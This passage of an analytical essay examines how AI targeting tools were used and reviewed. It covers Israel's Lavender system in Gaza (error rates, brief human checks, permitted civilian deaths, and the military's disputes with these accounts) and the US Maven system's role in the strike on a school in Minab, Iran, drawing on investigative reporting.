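The 90 per cent figure was the share of selected people who were affiliated with Hamas, so the wrong-target rate was about 10 per cent. If it had meant that Lavender classified 90 per cent of all residents correctly, the software would have mislabelled 230,000 people. The sample was large enough to be informative. If it contained 300 people and 30 were wrongly selected, the true wrong-target rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent.

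At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. At a 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 of them were misidentified. Because that rate comes from a sample of 300, the number could be anywhere from about 2,600 to 5,100.

The error rate may well have been higher than the sample's 10 per cent, because the threshold changed. One officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that the length of the list depended on "where you set the bar". Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, and a lower threshold later added 17,000 more, a quarter of them wrongly marked. The full list of 37,000 would then contain 6,250 errors, or 17 per cent.

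The result also depended on what counted as correct. People could be affiliated with Hamas without fighting for it, since Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct selections.

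Marking a person did not necessarily lead to an attack, because the army still had to find the person, estimate the harm to others and allocate a bomb. According to Gaza's health ministry, Israel killed some 15,000 Palestinians in the first six weeks, including many women and children, so most of the 37,000 marked people cannot have died in that period. There seems to be no public figure for how many marked people Israel killed, or how many of those had been marked by mistake.

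### Twenty seconds for each name

Once the army had approved the lists, the officers said, they had to treat Lavender's selections much like orders and didn't have to examine the intelligence behind them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day. This check was meant to confirm that the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice, because the army assumed that neither group had women in its military wing. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour per name, the review would take more than 150 officers a month.

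The same officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking the target's sex could reveal that a militant's wife now had his phone, but not that his brother did. If four fifths of the wrongly marked people were men, the check would have reduced the wrong-target rate only from 10 to about 8 per cent.

The officers describe following a rule, although this resembles automation bias. Israeli personnel in the experiments tended to distrust the software, and officers in Gaza might have questioned it more if they had been told to. Some officers were content with the arrangement. One said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

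### Strikes on family homes

Other programs tracked the marked people. One, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target entered the family home, which was usually the easiest place to find him. A source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For some senior commanders it permitted more than 100. Three sources said that, to save expensive bombs, the army attacked junior militants only with unguided ones, which usually destroyed the whole house. Sometimes the army struck after the target had left, because nobody had checked again beforehand.

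The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said the permissive limit on civilian deaths applied for most of his service. If the first officer is right, the campaign was ending at about the time the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists, and the software may have caused fewer deaths than expected from the number of people it marked.

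### The military's account

Israel's military, the IDF, published its own description of these tools (IDF, 2024) and updated it in October 2026. The description contradicts the officers on nearly every important point.

| Question | Officers' accounts | Israeli military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people and marks them as targets | A database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence |
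| What does an analyst check? | Mainly that the target is a man | Whether the person is a lawful target, using other intelligence as well |
| How many civilian deaths are acceptable? | A fixed number for each rank | Whatever an individual assessment of each strike allows |
| Who decides? | Officers who mostly accept the list | An operational commander, after other specialists have contributed |

The military also stresses that Lavender is not a list of people it has approved for attack. Much of its account describes what its regulations require or forbid, which leaves open whether officers followed them under pressure in October 2023. But it also calls the claim that its software selects targets autonomously "completely false", and argues that intelligence staff see only the early stages of the process. That is a fair point about the 20 seconds, because someone at a later stage may have looked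 for longer.

The IDF's denial to the Guardian that it uses AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" is harder to accept. Abraham obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture in which the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. The commander said it had helped to identify leaders of Hamas missile squads in 2021, but he also insisted that people of "flesh and blood" make the decisions. The lecture therefore supports the claim that software scored people, but it does not show how carefully officers checked the scores two years after the system's use in 2021.

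The sample check, its 90 per cent result and the 20-second reviews still rest on anonymous testimony. The officers who gave it served in the system and sometimes defended it, so they are less likely to have made this up, but outsiders can't inspect the sample or the approval records.

### What investigators have added since

There is now better evidence for the permitted number of civilian deaths. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports an investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation traced the change in that number to an order issued at 1 pm on 7 October 2023, which let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military accepts that commanders used such numbers, but says the numbers determined how senior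 the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to weigh each strike. The dispute is largely about whether officers actually did so.

A June 2025 investigation listed by +972 Magazine reported that the army was using an algorithm it knew was inaccurate to declare neighbourhoods empty before bombing them. Unlike Lavender's errors, this kind concerns the people around the target. The army says its directives do not allow forces to disregard civilians who stay after an evacuation warning.

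+972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* cites another of Abraham's findings, that an Israeli intelligence database implied 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians, or nearly five civilians for each fighter. Israeli officials estimate two or three civilians per fighter, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026). The database would overstate the civilian share if it missed many dead fighters, but even the official estimate means most of the dead were civilians.

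In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary featuring 24 anonymous Israeli military personnel and named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. In WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), they describe listening to children through hacked phones to learn whether a father was at home, and one says commanders approved the possible deaths of 500 civilians for a single target. In Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the military denies ever planning or approving a strike expected to kill anywhere near that many.

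The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that only one of the 24 interviewees supports the claim about 500 deaths, and that they mostly discuss different things, so they don't all confirm one another. Abraham replies that Guardian editors had access to the raw material and that the team verified the interviewees' identities and the cases they discussed. For now, the limit of 20 is much better established than the figure of 500.

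The army may never have learned how often Lavender was wrong in use. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish state broadcaster's summary of +972's work, reports that when a strike killed someone the algorithm had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, the army's statistics counted the killing of a wrongly marked man as a success. The same summary reports about 150 cases under review by August 2026, compared with tens of thousands of attacks. The military says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

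### Why policy did most of the harm in Gaza

If the officers are right, a more accurate system would have saved relatively few people. Suppose the army bombed the homes of 100 men whom Lavender had marked, 10 of them wrongly, and killed everyone inside. If each home also held ten other civilians, as in an example one officer gave, the strikes would have killed 1,010 civilians. With perfect identification, the army would have spared ten homes, but 900 civilians would still have died. A limit of five civilian deaths for each junior militant would have prevented all 100 strikes. One officer recalled that the limit fell to five for a time, which made it "really difficult for us to attack".

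The safeguards were the analyst's check, the estimate of collateral damage and the commander's approval. According to the officers, the analyst's check had become a formality and the collateral damage estimate allowed too many civilian deaths. The policy on civilian deaths was therefore the main cause of the harm, and the weak review made it somewhat worse.

Software still mattered because carrying out the policy required names and addresses. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The army announced that it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than 400 a day. Many of those were probably buildings, which a separate tool called the Gospel, or Habsora, suggests to analysts. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), a former Israeli chief of staff said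 the Gospel produced 100 targets in a day in 2021, while analysts had previously found 50 a year.

Ben Daniel's own evidence complicates the argument. He relays an account in which Prime Minister Netanyahu, told two days into the war that the army had struck 1,500 targets, asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the list of approved targets was not that long. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told the army to "bring down buildings". A government with that attitude might have bombed heavily without any list. The software probably had its greatest effect on attacks on junior militants in their homes, since the army had no other quick way to identify so many of them.

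### Maven and the first day in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, and they relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data into a single picture for commanders, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It is used after the first intelligence reports and before the reviews by specialists, lawyers and commanders. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but before this attack Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

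American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck one of them, the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab, during the school day. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children were killed. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

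### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that there had been several chances to discover that the land's use had changed.

| Chance to find the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
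| Satellite images, 2017–18 | They showed new walls between school and base, then a football pitch and play markings, but nobody corrected the main record |
| An analyst's note, 2019 | The analyst logged the changes in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database |
| Target selection in Maven | The site went in with its old military classification and emerged as a recommended target for the first day |
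| Review at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack | Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | None of them examined the site |

Press reports offer three compatible explanations: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The old record put the school on the target list, the analyst's note could have corrected it, and staff who expected Maven to find such problems had less reason to check for themselves. The people choosing targets may never have seen the note, in which case they didn't ignore it.

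It is unclear why anyone expected Maven to detect old data. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, although users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

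Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, some of which it has reportedly caught. The company's defence may be contractually right, but the new function suggests that software could have done the check that Centcom staff wrongly assumed it was doing. A force that gives officers such a system has to tell them plainly what it doesn't check.

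Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is plausible that he didn't know, since Anthropic cannot see what the military asks its models. For the same reason, Anthropic can't tell from its own records whether its model contributed to a disaster.

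### The review that did not happen

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent such mistakes. The teams map the civilians around a target and propose less dangerous ways to attack it. Their review was never mandatory, but it had become routine. Defense Secretary Hegseth then cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Planners also chose not to involve the specialists in this operation.

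One person spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need about 21 eight-hour days, and ten people would need about two. Bloomberg's sources don't know whether such a review would have raised questions about the school. It seems fairly likely that it would have, because the evidence included a playground visible on commercial satellite images.

The outdated record directly caused the strike, and Maven is not known to have misidentified anything. But a large target database will always contain some outdated entries, and reviewers are supposed to catch them before a strike. The failure of review was therefore probably the main reason a wrong entry led to 156 deaths. Correct data would have prevented this strike, whereas in Gaza most of the bystanders would have died even if every target had been identified correctly.

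The review failed largely because of policy. Officials blamed the staff cuts and the order to make the first day overwhelming, which left less time to finalise targets. Speed is militarily useful when a target may move, as a missile launcher can. But the school was a fixed building on a site that analysts had known for years, so planners could have checked it long before the war.

### The unpublished inquiry

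*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) reported within days of the strike that American military investigators thought U.S. forces were probably responsible. Centcom then appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation. *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (Fox News, 2026) quotes Hegseth as promising, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it."

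President Trump had suggested that Iran was to blame, but weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, linked the damage to an American attack. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

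Officials told Bloomberg in September that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for several months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing later Bloomberg reporting, said Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after 3 November at the earliest. On 27 November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon still had not released its findings and that Washington had not acknowledged responsibility. The account of over-reliance on Maven therefore still comes from unnamed officials. Outsiders can't check who at Centcom expected the software to catch old data, or whether anyone had told them it would.
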